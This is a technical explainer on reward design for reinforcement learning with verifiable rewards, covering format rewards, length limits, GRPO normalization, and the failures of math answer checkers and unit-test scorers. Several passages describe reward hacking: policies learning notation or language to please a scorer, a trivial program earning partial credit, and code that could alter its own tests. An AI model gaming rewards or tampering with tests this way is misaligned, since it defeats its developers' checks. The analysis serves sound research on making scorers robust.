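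The best question set depended on the template. With the R1 template, scores plateaued at a lower level when the model trained on a narrow set. With the Qwen template, training on GSM8K nearly doubled accuracy and gave the best final result, even though its problems are much easier than the benchmarks. The proposed explanation is that a well-matched template preserves the model's existing reasoning, which even easy problems can reinforce, while a mismatched template requires practice on a wide range of problems. I expect the general pattern to carry over to other models, but this experiment covers only one small model with unusually strong mathematical pretraining.

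A similar recovery can follow a mismatch caused by earlier fine-tuning. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compared several ways to prepare a model for RLVR. Fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without written reasoning gave the lowest accuracy before RLVR and the highest after it. The paper attributes the initial drop to a temporary format mismatch that RLVR repaired. A low score at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of a policy's final score, provided the policy earns some reward.

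#### Short and long instructions

A template can also describe how to reason. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared a short prompt close to R1-Zero's with a long one. The long prompt kept the same tags but added advice to check steps, revisit earlier ones and use phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models with each prompt. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached higher test accuracy with the short prompt, perhaps because it couldn't follow the detailed instructions in the long one. The 7-billion-parameter model was about equally accurate with both, but its responses were shorter with the long prompt. That is a little surprising, since the kind of second-guessing recommended in the long prompt usually makes responses longer. They interpret the shorter responses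 as more efficient reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues also matched the prompt to the model in their SimpleRL-Zoo experiments. Their weaker base models got only the question and a request to think step by step, while the stronger ones got chat markers and an instruction to box the answer. In preliminary runs, the more complex prompt led weak models to produce much irrelevant text early on, which made training unstable.

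### Four ways to enforce a format

Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let f be 1 for a valid format and 0 for an invalid one, and let λ be the weight on format. The common rules are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no format term:}\quad & R = c\\
\text{gate:}\quad & R = c f\\
\text{bonus:}\quad & R = c + \lambda f\\
\text{penalty:}\quad & R = c f - \lambda(1-f)
\end{aligned}
$$

A gate gives credit for a correct answer only if the format is valid. Chen and colleagues use a gate that gives zero to any response whose final answer isn't in a box. R1-Zero uses a format bonus with λ = 1. A penalty replaces the whole reward with −λ when the format is invalid.

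| Rule | Correct, valid | Correct, invalid | Wrong, valid | Wrong, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format term | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus, λ = 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bonus, λ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The second column applies only if the scorer can parse an answer in an invalid format. Often it can't, and then a reward function with no format term works like a gate, which is easy to overlook.

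GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the advantages. Adding 1 to each entry in the penalty row gives 2, 0, 1 and 0, which matches the bonus with λ = 1 except for correct answers in an invalid format. If the scorer can't parse those answers, the two rules produce identical advantages and therefore have the same effect on training.

A gate and a bonus differ most at the start of training. If the scorer reads only boxed answers, and the policy boxes 5% of its answers and half of those boxed answers are correct, the pass rate under a gate is 2.5%. A group of eight responses is then informative, meaning that its rewards differ, 18% of the time. Under a bonus, a group is informative whenever it mixes boxed and unboxed responses, which happens 34% of the time. The policy therefore learns the format sooner with a bonus, but some early updates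 reinforce wrong answers because they are boxed. Once every response is valid, the whole group receives the same bonus, so it no longer affects the advantages.

### When a small weight has a large effect

A format weight of 0.2 may not be a minor incentive next to a correctness weight of 1.0. Its effect depends on the group of sampled responses and on how the algorithm scales the rewards.

Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, but four are well formatted. Those four get a reward of 0.2 and the rest get 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 for the formatted responses and −1 for the others. An even split between correct and wrong answers would give the same values, so the update is as strong for putting a wrong answer in a box as for answering correctly.

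Without the division, the formatted wrong answers get +0.1 and the unformatted ones get −0.1, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 for the split in correctness. The effect of the format reward is then proportional to its weight.

In fact, the division removes λ from the calculation entirely when all the answers are equally correct. A weight of 0.001 would give the same +1 and −1. The weight only matters in groups where correctness also varies. If four of the eight answers are correct, the scorer can read all of them, and half of each kind are well formatted, the advantages are:

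| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, valid format | 1.2 | +1.18 |
| Correct, invalid format | 1.0 | +0.78 |
| Wrong, valid format | 0.2 | −0.78 |
| Wrong, invalid format | 0.0 | −1.18 |

A valid format is worth 0.39 here but 2 in the all-wrong group, about five times as much. Hard problems produce mostly all-wrong groups, so a policy that doesn't yet format its answers consistently may get most of its updates on those problems from formatting.

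Lowering λ doesn't solve this, but changing the normalization does. Dr. GRPO removes the division by the group's standard deviation, and another option is to divide by the whole batch's instead. In *Part I*, a comparison of common training techniques, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that after subtracting the group's mean, dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's. They tested this for other reasons, but if the batch's standard deviation is 0.5, the format split produces advantages of only +0.2 and −0.2.

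*DAPO*'s dynamic sampling also helps, because its condition counts correct answers rather than comparing rewards. It discards a group of eight wrong answers even if their formatting varies. An implementation that checks whether the rewards differ would keep that group and train the model on the formatting differences.

### Evidence against strict format rewards

Zeng and colleagues tested a harsh format rule by comparing their usual reward, which depends only on correctness, with one that gave −1 to any response without the required format. Llama-3.1-8B, which was bad at following the format, soon wrote much longer responses with no gain in accuracy, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start but still did worse later in training, and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the scorer should be able to check an answer without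 imposing rigid rules on its form.

The result for Llama makes sense given the rewards. A correct answer without a box gets −1 and a wrong answer in a box gets 0, so boxing any answer earns more reward than solving the problem in plain text. A model that rarely uses boxes will first learn to use them, and training will discourage much of its correct reasoning until it does.

The decline in Qwen is harder to explain, since the model had little left to learn about the format. The penalty may also favor shorter reasoning, because a response that runs out of tokens has no box and gets −1, while a short wrong answer gets 0. However, in the team's main runs with correctness-only rewards, most models hit the token limit in fewer than 5% of their responses, so this is probably not the full explanation.

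This experiment is good evidence against a large penalty for base models, but I don't think it justifies avoiding format rewards altogether, because it tested neither a small bonus nor a gate on its own. R1-Zero trained successfully with a format bonus as large as its reward for correctness, though it started from a far larger model that could presumably follow the template much better.

### Reasons to reward format

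The simplest argument for a format reward is that an extractor can find an answer more reliably in one known place than in plain text. This matters more when the response is long and contains many intermediate results.

Tags also let a designer treat the reasoning and the answer differently. *DeepSeek-R1* gives interpretability and later analysis as reasons for putting the reasoning in tags. In R1's training on general requests, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety reward model scored the whole response. Scoring only the summary requires a reliable boundary between it and the reasoning.

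The third reason is readability. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response, since its reward didn't depend on the language of the reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The count covers the reasoning, and the trainer adds the result directly to the rest of the reward. DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the language became steadily less consistent during training. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer readable output.

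Unlike a tag check, this reward can take any value from 0 to 1, so two responses rarely get the same score. Suppose eight responses are all correct, but four are entirely in the target language and the other four are 98% in it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them +1 and −1 again. The language reward can therefore cause full-size updates on problems the policy already solves reliably, even when the differences are too small to matter to a reader. DeepSeek's version of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, but I can't tell from the published results whether this contributed to the loss in coding.

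### The token limit as a format rule

Every training run sets a maximum response length. If the policy hits the limit before it states an answer, the extractor finds nothing and the verifier returns the score for a wrong answer. With a limit of L tokens, the reward becomes

$$R_L(x,y) = c(x,y)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,|y| \le L\,]$$

where |y| is the length the response would have had without the limit. This is a gate, with "finished in time" as the required format. The policy can raise its reward by solving more problems or by reasoning more briefly.

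A length limit can greatly reduce the pass rate. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages with increasing limits. At the start, about 30% of responses exceeded the first limit of 8,000 tokens. If 60% of responses would have been correct without a limit, and long responses were as likely to be correct as short ones, the limit would have cut the pass rate to 42%.

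In practice the loss is probably smaller, because long responses are wrong more often. On MATH problems, Chen and colleagues found that the correct responses of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 3,300 tokens, and its incorrect ones about 14,400. Many unfinished responses would have failed anyway, so scoring them as wrong is often right. The remaining errors are still systematic, because they mostly affect problems that need long solutions.

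Changing the length limit during training changes the objective, and the policy responds quickly. DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and accuracy and response length jumped. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), the first version of NVIDIA's recipe, describes the same pattern on a smaller scale. Under an 8,000-token limit, the policy first lost accuracy as it compressed its reasoning, then recovered over 1,000 to 2,000 steps. When the limit rose to 16,000, the average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%.

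A tight limit can help as a temporary stage. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, the stage with an 8,000-token limit lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4 to 44.6 and cut the average response from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000. But the next stage, with a 16,000-token limit, raised accuracy to 56.7, compared with 51.8 for a run that skipped the first stage. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned long-winded reasoning from a much larger one and had to make it more concise before it could use extra length well. Training longer in the first stage didn't consistently help, so most of the benefit seems to come early.

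### Penalizing or masking unfinished responses

*DAPO* argues that penalizing unfinished responses adds noise, since it may discourage good reasoning just because it is long. Its first remedy, overlong filtering, masks these responses so that their tokens don't contribute to the update. This was the first change the team made to plain GRPO, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 30 to 36.

The second remedy, soft overlong punishment, replaces the sudden cutoff with a gradual one:

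$$
R_{\text{length}}(y)=
\begin{cases}
0, & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[2pt]
\dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[6pt]
-1, & |y|>L_{\max}
\end{cases}
$$

DAPO set L_max to 20,480 tokens and L_cache to 4,096. A response gets no penalty up to 16,384 tokens, −0.5 at 18,432 and −1 at the limit. The trainer adds this penalty to a correctness reward of +1 or −1, so a correct response at the limit gets 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. If the correctness reward were 1 or 0, both responses would get 0, so the scale of that reward is worth checking before copying the formula. Adding the soft punishment raised the score from 38 to 41, but this gain, like the one from filtering, depends on the order in which the team added its changes.

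#### When masking helps

Later experiments suggest that masking is mainly useful when the limit is short. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compared masking with a negative reward for unfinished responses at each stage of its mathematics training:

| Token limit | Effect of masking |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | Clear benefit |
| 16,000 | Smaller benefit |
| 24,000 | Almost no difference |
| 32,000 | Worse than penalizing |

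With a limit of 8,000 tokens, many unfinished responses were reasonable attempts, so penalizing them added a lot of noise. With a limit of 32,000, penalizing them taught the policy to be more concise. The final model trained without masking scored 71.4 on AIME 2024 and 48.0 on one set of coding problems, compared with 70.2 and 45.1 for the model trained with masking. The coding result is more convincing, because the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.7 for its AIME 2024 scores and a difference of 1.2 could easily be chance. The model trained without masking also scored higher when both could write up to 64,000 tokens in testing, which counts against the idea that masking prepares a model for longer responses.

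*Part I* found much the same with 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Masking helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens but only a little at 20,000. At the longer limit, more of the unfinished responses were repetitive or had failed to stop, and training probably should discourage them. But masking also reduced the share of repetitive responses that never ended, so a penalty isn't the only way to deal with them.

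Neither remedy works everywhere. *VL Norm* (2025) found both ineffective for a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Masking led to the longest responses and soft punishment to the shortest, which the paper says limited exploration.

Differences in masking may explain part of this variation, because "overlong filtering" could reasonably refer to masking unfinished responses either after or before the mean is computed. Suppose a group of eight has three correct responses, two wrong ones and three unfinished ones. If the trainer counts the unfinished responses as wrong when it computes the mean and then masks them, each correct response gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. The advantages of the five finished responses have a positive sum, so the update still favors finishing in time. If the trainer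 removes the unfinished responses before computing the mean, the advantages are +0.82 and −1.22, which sum to zero across the five responses, and this preference disappears.

Some designers want length limits to encourage shorter responses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a limit of 12,000 tokens without masking for this purpose, though in a stage that trained on human preferences rather than verifiable answers.

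Chen and colleagues rewarded length directly by adding the response's length, as a fraction of the maximum, to a correctness reward of +1 or −1. Any correct response still scored higher than any wrong one, but among wrong responses the longest scored best. Responses grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and accuracy fell. The experiment shows that longer responses can result from better reasoning without causing it.

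### Length bias in the loss

The algorithm can make updates depend on response length even when the reward does not. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, so each token's share of the update is the response's advantage divided by the response's length.

Suppose two wrong responses each have an advantage of −1, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000. Dividing by length gives each token −0.002 in the short response and −0.0002 in the long one, so the update discourages the long response one-tenth as strongly per token. Among correct responses, short ones get stronger reinforcement per token. Liu and colleagues, who identified this bias, argue that it pushes the policy toward brief correct answers and long wrong ones.

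Standard GRPO divides each response's loss by its length. This offers another explanation for why responses steadily grow longer during R1-Zero-style training, a trend many people have taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead, prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. Responses still grew somewhat while the reward was rising, so the length bias accounts for only part of the trend. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked.

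*DAPO* uses a different correction, dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally and longer responses have more influence overall. This added only one point on AIME 2024, but the team reports more stable training and healthier growth in response length. *Part I* found that the change helped an 8-billion-parameter base model, while an already fine-tuned model of the same size usually did better with the original averaging. The mathematical argument against dividing by length is sound, but following it apparently doesn't improve results for every starting model.

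The choice of averaging also affects how strongly the token limit shapes the policy. Unfinished responses are the longest in any group, so standard GRPO discourages each of their tokens the least. Suppose one response hits a limit of 8,000 tokens, another gives a wrong answer after 1,000, and both have the same negative advantage. Standard GRPO gives both responses equal total weight in the update. If every token counts equally, the unfinished response has eight times the weight, so the same limit is much stricter unless the trainer masks unfinished responses.

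## Checking final answers with rules

Even if a response finishes in time and puts a correct answer in the right place, it earns no reward when the scorer fails to recognize that the answer equals the reference. For example, "1/2", "0.5" and `\frac{2}{4}` all represent the same number. Rule-based checkers handle such variation with string rules, a parser and some algebra. When they make a mistake, they usually reject a correct answer.

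### From a response to a verdict

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is a popular open-source checker for mathematical answers. Suppose the reference is 0.5 and a response ends with `\boxed{\dfrac{2}{4}\text{ cm}}`. The checker gets from this text to a verdict in four steps:

1. Extraction: the checker searches the response with a list of patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, it tries the last match first. Here it finds the contents of the box.
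2. Normalization: string rules remove differences that don't matter mathematically. They replace `\dfrac`, a command for a larger fraction, with `\frac`, and drop the unit.
3. Parsing: a grammar for LaTeX, the typesetting language that models use for formulas, converts the string into an object in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. The result is the fraction 1/2.
4. Comparison: the checker starts with cheap tests, such as whether the two strings or structures match. It then tests whether the numbers agree within a tolerance, and whether the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero. Here the numerical test succeeds.

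Symbolic simplification can take a very long time, so scorers set a time limit. The default in *MathRubric*, a scorer built on Math-Verify, is five seconds. If a timeout counts as a wrong answer, a correct but complicated expression can be marked wrong, and the result can depend on how busy the machine is.

The next table shows one failure at each step. The extraction, parsing and comparison examples come from Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), which describes an older checker the company used to rank models. Replacing that checker raised the average score by 4.66 points. The other two examples come from Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026).

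| Step | Answer | Reference | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | So it's `\frac{1}{9}` | 1/9 | The checker looks for the phrase "Final answer is" and finds nothing |
| Normalization | `\frac{1}{2}.` | `\frac{1}{2}` | Math-Verify rejects the answer because of the final period |
| Parsing | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | The same equation | The parser returns only 0 |
| Comparison | 0.333333 | 1/3 | The checker doesn't allow for rounding |
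| Crash | A set such as {1, 2} | The same set | A SymPy-based checker raises an error and gives no verdict |

A lenient extractor, by contrast, can find an answer that the response never gave. Hugging Face advises against combining the search for multiple-choice letters with other kinds of extraction, because the letter search often picks up a stray A, B, C or D from the text. Math-Verify returns the first match that parses, so if the response's actual answer doesn't parse, it may extract some other expression instead.

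The MATH scorer in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library tests answers for symbolic equivalence if the user has installed Math-Verify, and otherwise compares them as plain strings. The same training script can therefore optimize different objectives on different machines.

### When equivalence is too generous

A relative tolerance ε accepts an answer a for a reference r if

$$|a - r| \le \varepsilon\,|r|$$

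With a relative tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁴, the checker rejects 10,000 when the reference is 9,999, because the allowed error is 0.9999. When the reference is 10,000, the allowed error is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes. The allowed error keeps growing with the reference. If the answer to a counting problem is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, the checker accepts 209 different integers, including the rounded value 1,048,600.

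Xin tested a checker with this tolerance on answers that were off by one. It accepted none of them when the reference was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The overall false-positive rate was 16.0%, but that figure depends on the share of large references in the test. A prompt set of AIME problems would avoid these errors because its answers never exceed 999, but one with many counting problems would not. The simplest fix is to compare integers exactly and use a tolerance only for decimals. An absolute tolerance would instead cause errors on small numbers. For example, a margin of 0.001 accepts 0.002 when the answer is 0.0015.

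A checker that tests only for exact equivalence can also accept too much, because in some problems the form is part of the answer. For example, 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 equals 79.637, so the checker would accept a response that copies the question into a box. Similarly, if the task is to factor x² − 1, it would accept the unfactored expression.

Math-Verify treats inequalities and intervals asymmetrically. If the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, the answer (1, 2) passes, but if the reference is the interval (1, 2), the answer 1 < x < 2 fails. Hugging Face chose this rule because a policy could otherwise learn to answer "solve this inequality" by repeating the inequality. The rule prevents that false positive but also causes some false negatives, such as rejecting k < −5 when the reference is (−∞, −5).

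### Testing checkers on rewritten answers

Measuring false negatives usually requires someone to decide which rejected answers were correct. Xin avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a space or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`. These rewrites are correct by construction, so every rejection is a false negative. Rewrites that change the value, such as adding 1, test for false positives in the same way.

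The audit applied 43 rewriting rules in 14 categories to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, one reading LaTeX and the other reading plain expressions such as 1/2. The third was a string normalizer from the *DeepSeekMath* line of work. The fourth was a cascade that tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison with the tolerance above, then SymPy.

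| Checker | Accepted | No verdict | Accepted when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 95.2% | 0% | 95.2% |
| SymPy cascade | 87.3% | 12.7% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 0% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 0% | 53.8% |

These percentages aren't quite comparable. Xin counted only the kinds of rewrite each checker is supposed to handle, so the totals range from 22,953 to 31,266. On a common set of 31,266 rewrites, the two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9%. The string normalizer and the SymPy cascade, which share far less code, disagreed on only 0.4% of the rewrites that both could check.

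The half-and-half disagreement is a good reason to report a checker's configuration, but it doesn't mean Math-Verify is unreliable when set up well. Hugging Face recommends reading LaTeX and plain expressions together in model output, but neither configuration did. Also, 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, because sets and intervals are rare in the real datasets. Without the synthetic answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the SymPy cascade came slightly ahead of the string normalizer.

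#### Whitespace and punctuation

Changes in whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration. Xin concludes that the main problem is string cleanup, which is easy to fix, rather than difficult LaTeX grammar.

This share depends heavily on the mix of rewrites, though, because half of the test's rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. The configuration rejected 37.2% of these and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, so a prompt set with many set-valued answers would have a different main problem. A trailing period may also be rarer in training than in the audit, since a policy that boxes its answer will usually put the period outside the box.

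#### Counting crashes separately

The SymPy cascade never rejected a correct answer. All of its failures were errors that prevented a verdict, and it failed this way on all 634 rewritten sets and all 2,062 unreduced fractions. The parser needed work, but a designer who saw only the 87.3% figure might try to improve the equivalence test instead.

Counting crashes as rejections also makes false-positive rates look too low. If a checker crashes on every answer that is a set, it never accepts a wrong one, so its measured false-positive rate on sets is zero.

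When the answer checker crashes during training, the reward is often set to 0, the same as for a wrong answer. According to Hugging Face's *Releases* page for Math-Verify, version 0.8.0 added an option that passes internal errors on to the calling program. Without this option, the library records errors only in its debugging log, so a trainer can count crashes only if the option is turned on.

The audit included no training runs. Real responses don't contain these rewrites in the same proportions, so the acceptance rates can't predict how many of a particular policy's correct responses a checker will reject. The rates are most useful for finding bugs before a run starts.

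### False negatives in real responses

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to generate four responses to each of about 250,000 problems. Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer. Two larger language models reviewed these rejections and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. A manual check of 200 of those 87,000 responses found that 199 were correct.

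The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects. If nearly all of the other 774,000 or so responses passed, the false-negative rate was about 10%. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar rate, 10.4%, for a rule-based checker that had no false positives on MATH-500.

The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. For example, one reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the response was only "odd". Differences in formatting and notation were the next most common cause. Some cases are debatable because the study's categories include 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%, which a designer who wants exact answers would be right to reject.

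Xu and colleagues also tracked these errors while training two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems. On average, about 20% of responses were false negatives. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct response in 50% of the groups, while the language models found none in 35%. So in roughly 15% of groups, the policy had solved the problem at least once but got no signal from it.

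#### Reviewing rejections with a small model

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether a rejected answer was actually correct. Its input is the problem, the reference answer and the extracted answer, and it outputs only "True" or "False". The trainer calls it only after Prime Verifier has rejected a response, and these calls add about 6% to the training time. A version that wrote out its reasoning first did about as well, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

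The next table compares training with Prime Verifier alone and training with TinyV added.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 | 62.65 | 69.08 |
| MATH-500 | 72.40 | 73.40 | 79.80 | 80.80 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 | 48.19 | 53.01 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.65 | 32.40 | 38.04 | 37.00 |
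| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 | 57.17 | 59.97 |

The averages rose by 2.6 and 2.8 points, but most of this came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues built from cases where Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer. Without that set, the gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The 1.6-point gain comes mainly from AMC. The AMC scores are consistent with a test of 83 problems, which would make the improvement there four more correct answers.

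The training problems also came from cases with known false negatives, so the effect on an ordinary prompt set is probably smaller. The result is good evidence that repairing false negatives helps on problems whose answers are hard to check, but weak evidence that it improves mathematical performance in general.

In the same experiments, training on 5,000 problems with easily checked answers gave the lowest scores on HardVerify-Math, 53.0 and 55.8. Choosing problems to suit the scorer may therefore leave a policy less prepared for the kinds of answers the scorer can't handle, although the two training sets also differed in other ways.

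#### Why a second opinion adds false positives

If a second judge reviews only rejections, it can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse. Write ρ⁻ and ρ⁺ for the rules' false-negative and false-positive rates. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction r of the correct responses it sees and a fraction s of the wrong ones. The combined rates are

$$\rho^-_{\text{new}} = \rho^-(1-r), \qquad \rho^+_{\text{new}} = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+)\,s$$

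False negatives can only fall, and false positives can only rise. Whether this is a good trade depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose the rules reject 10% of correct responses and accept no wrong ones, while the judge accepts 90% of the correct responses it reviews and 5% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 responses to each problem, the judge would change the following verdicts:

| Correct responses | Correct ones recovered | Wrong ones accepted |
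|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 45 | 25 |
| 20 of 1,000 | 2 | 49 |

On the harder problem, the rules accept 18 responses, all correct. With the judge, about 69 responses earn a reward, and more than two thirds of them are wrong. These errors matter especially on hard problems, where GRPO reinforces each rare success most strongly.

The loss of precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) also appears with real checkers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) added a general 1.5-billion-parameter model to Math-Verify as a judge. On one dataset, the share of correct responses accepted rose from 87.7% to 92.0%, while precision fell from 98.8% to 95.0%. A designer could limit this loss by using the judge only on problems that the policy already solves fairly often, or only when the rules fail to parse an answer.

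### What a false negative teaches

Huang and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem whose reference answer is π/4. A response of 45° is correct, but a rule-based checker rejects it. Suppose three responses in a group of eight give π/4, three give 45° and two are wrong. The π/4 responses get a positive advantage, while the 45° responses get the same negative advantage as the wrong ones.

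The update discourages the correct geometry in the 45° responses but reinforces the same geometry in the π/4 responses. The main consistent difference between the two kinds of correct response is the notation, so over many groups the policy learns to write angles in radians, which raises its reward without making it better at geometry.

A model can learn much more than notation from a scorer's rules. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained a Qwen model with a scorer that rejected every response in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

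The policy can learn the accepted form from a problem only if it sometimes answers that problem in that form, although a habit of using radians may carry over from other problems.

The references also have to follow a pattern the policy can learn. If they always give angles in radians, the false negatives gradually disappear as the policy adapts. If half use degrees and half use radians, with no hint in the question, the policy can't reliably match the notation and the errors continue. One problem in HardVerify-Math is to find how long two people need to finish a job together. The exact answer is 84/13 days, but the reference is 6.46, and the question doesn't mention rounding to two decimals.

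A useful check before training is to group the rejected responses by the form of their answers and see whether the references follow one convention. If they do, the mismatch mostly just slows training somewhat, and stating the convention in the template can prevent even that. Inconsistent references permanently lower the reward that a perfect policy could earn, so fixing them matters more.

### Units, sets and science answers

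Units are difficult because a checker has to convert between them as well as recognize them. If the normalizer removes the unit from both strings and the reference is 10 cm, "10 m" passes and the correct answer "0.1 m" fails. Keeping the units as text fixes the first error but not the second, and it also rejects correct responses that leave out a unit the question already stated. A complete solution needs a conversion table and a rule for missing units. Similarly, a checker that converts 10% to 0.1 needs a rule for whether a reference of 10 means ten or ten percent.

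With sets and lists, the same string can mean different things. The answer (1, 2) might be a point, an open interval or two solutions, and order matters for a point but not for a set of solutions. An example in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation for another checker, treats {1,2} and {2,1} as equal with a special option for sets enabled. That option would be wrong for coordinates, so one global setting can't suit a prompt set that contains both. Storing each answer's type with the reference would solve this, but someone has to add the types.

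Science questions have these problems too, and their answers can also be approximate values, chemical names or short explanations. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter model. The checkers accepted 78% to 95% of the correct answers on four mathematics datasets, but only 35% to 58% on a general science dataset. At 35%, about two thirds of correct answers would get the same reward as wrong ones. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise concludes that the choice of verifier matters most when the training data is hard to verify.

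### Moving the work to the policy

A designer can avoid much of this complexity by asking for a narrower output format. The prompt template might request an exact fraction in lowest terms, an angle in radians, or a length in centimeters without the unit. The scorer then needs fewer rules because the policy normalizes its own answer.

Hugging Face recommends something similar when Math-Verify provides a training reward. The suggested settings turn off the repair of malformed commands, minor formatting fixes and the splitting of equations, so the policy has to produce valid LaTeX. They would be too strict for measuring mathematical ability, because a missing brace would count as a mathematical error. They make more sense in training, because the policy can learn to include the brace and because fewer repair rules make it less likely that a wrong answer is accidentally turned into a right one.

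However, every conversion gives the policy another chance to fail. A response that solves a physics problem but makes a mistake converting meters to centimeters earns the same reward as one that gets the physics wrong. A weak base model may lose most of its early rewards this way, much as Llama-3.1-8B did under a strict format penalty.

The narrowest option is to keep only problems with simple answers. A tutorial from CAMEL-AI, an open-source project for building agents, keeps only the MATH problems with integer answers because the library had no general checker for mathematical expressions. This makes scoring almost trivial but removes every problem whose answer is a fraction, formula, set or interval. *DAPO* kept some of these problems by rewriting them to have integer answers.

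A clear format instruction and a fairly strict checker are probably the best choice when the policy is capable and the prompt set has mostly numerical answers, because the policy can learn the format quickly and false positives stay rare. For science questions, or for a model that still struggles to follow instructions, a checker this strict would reject too many correct answers, so a more flexible scorer is better despite its additional false positives.

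## Checking responses with tests, constraints and proofs

Many tasks have no single correct answer for a scorer to compare with the response. Two correct programs may share almost no code, and a request for a 200-word story has many good responses. For these tasks, the scorer checks whether the response has a particular property, and the policy gets the same reward for any response that has it.

| Scorer | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
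|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | All other inputs |
| Puzzle checker | The solution follows every rule in the checker | Any rule the checker omits |
| Constraint checker | The text has the required feature, such as a word count | Whether the text answers the request |
| Lean proof checker | The formal statement follows from the permitted axioms | Whether that statement matches the intended problem |

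### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected output. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a typical scorer, which extracts the Python code from the response and runs it with the problem's tests in an isolated process limited to 10 seconds and 2 GB of memory. The reward is the share of tests that pass, minus a penalty if the code crashes, times out or has a syntax error.

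Partial credit can reward a program that solves nothing. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime, and six of the ten tests use non-prime numbers. A program that always returns "False" scores 0.6, so it gets a positive advantage if the other attempts in its group score lower. Requiring every test to pass avoids this, but then a program with one small bug scores the same as an empty one, and hard problems produce more zero-variance groups.

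A program written by the policy must not be able to change the tests or the code that runs them, because it could then pass without solving the problem.

#### An experiment with weak tests

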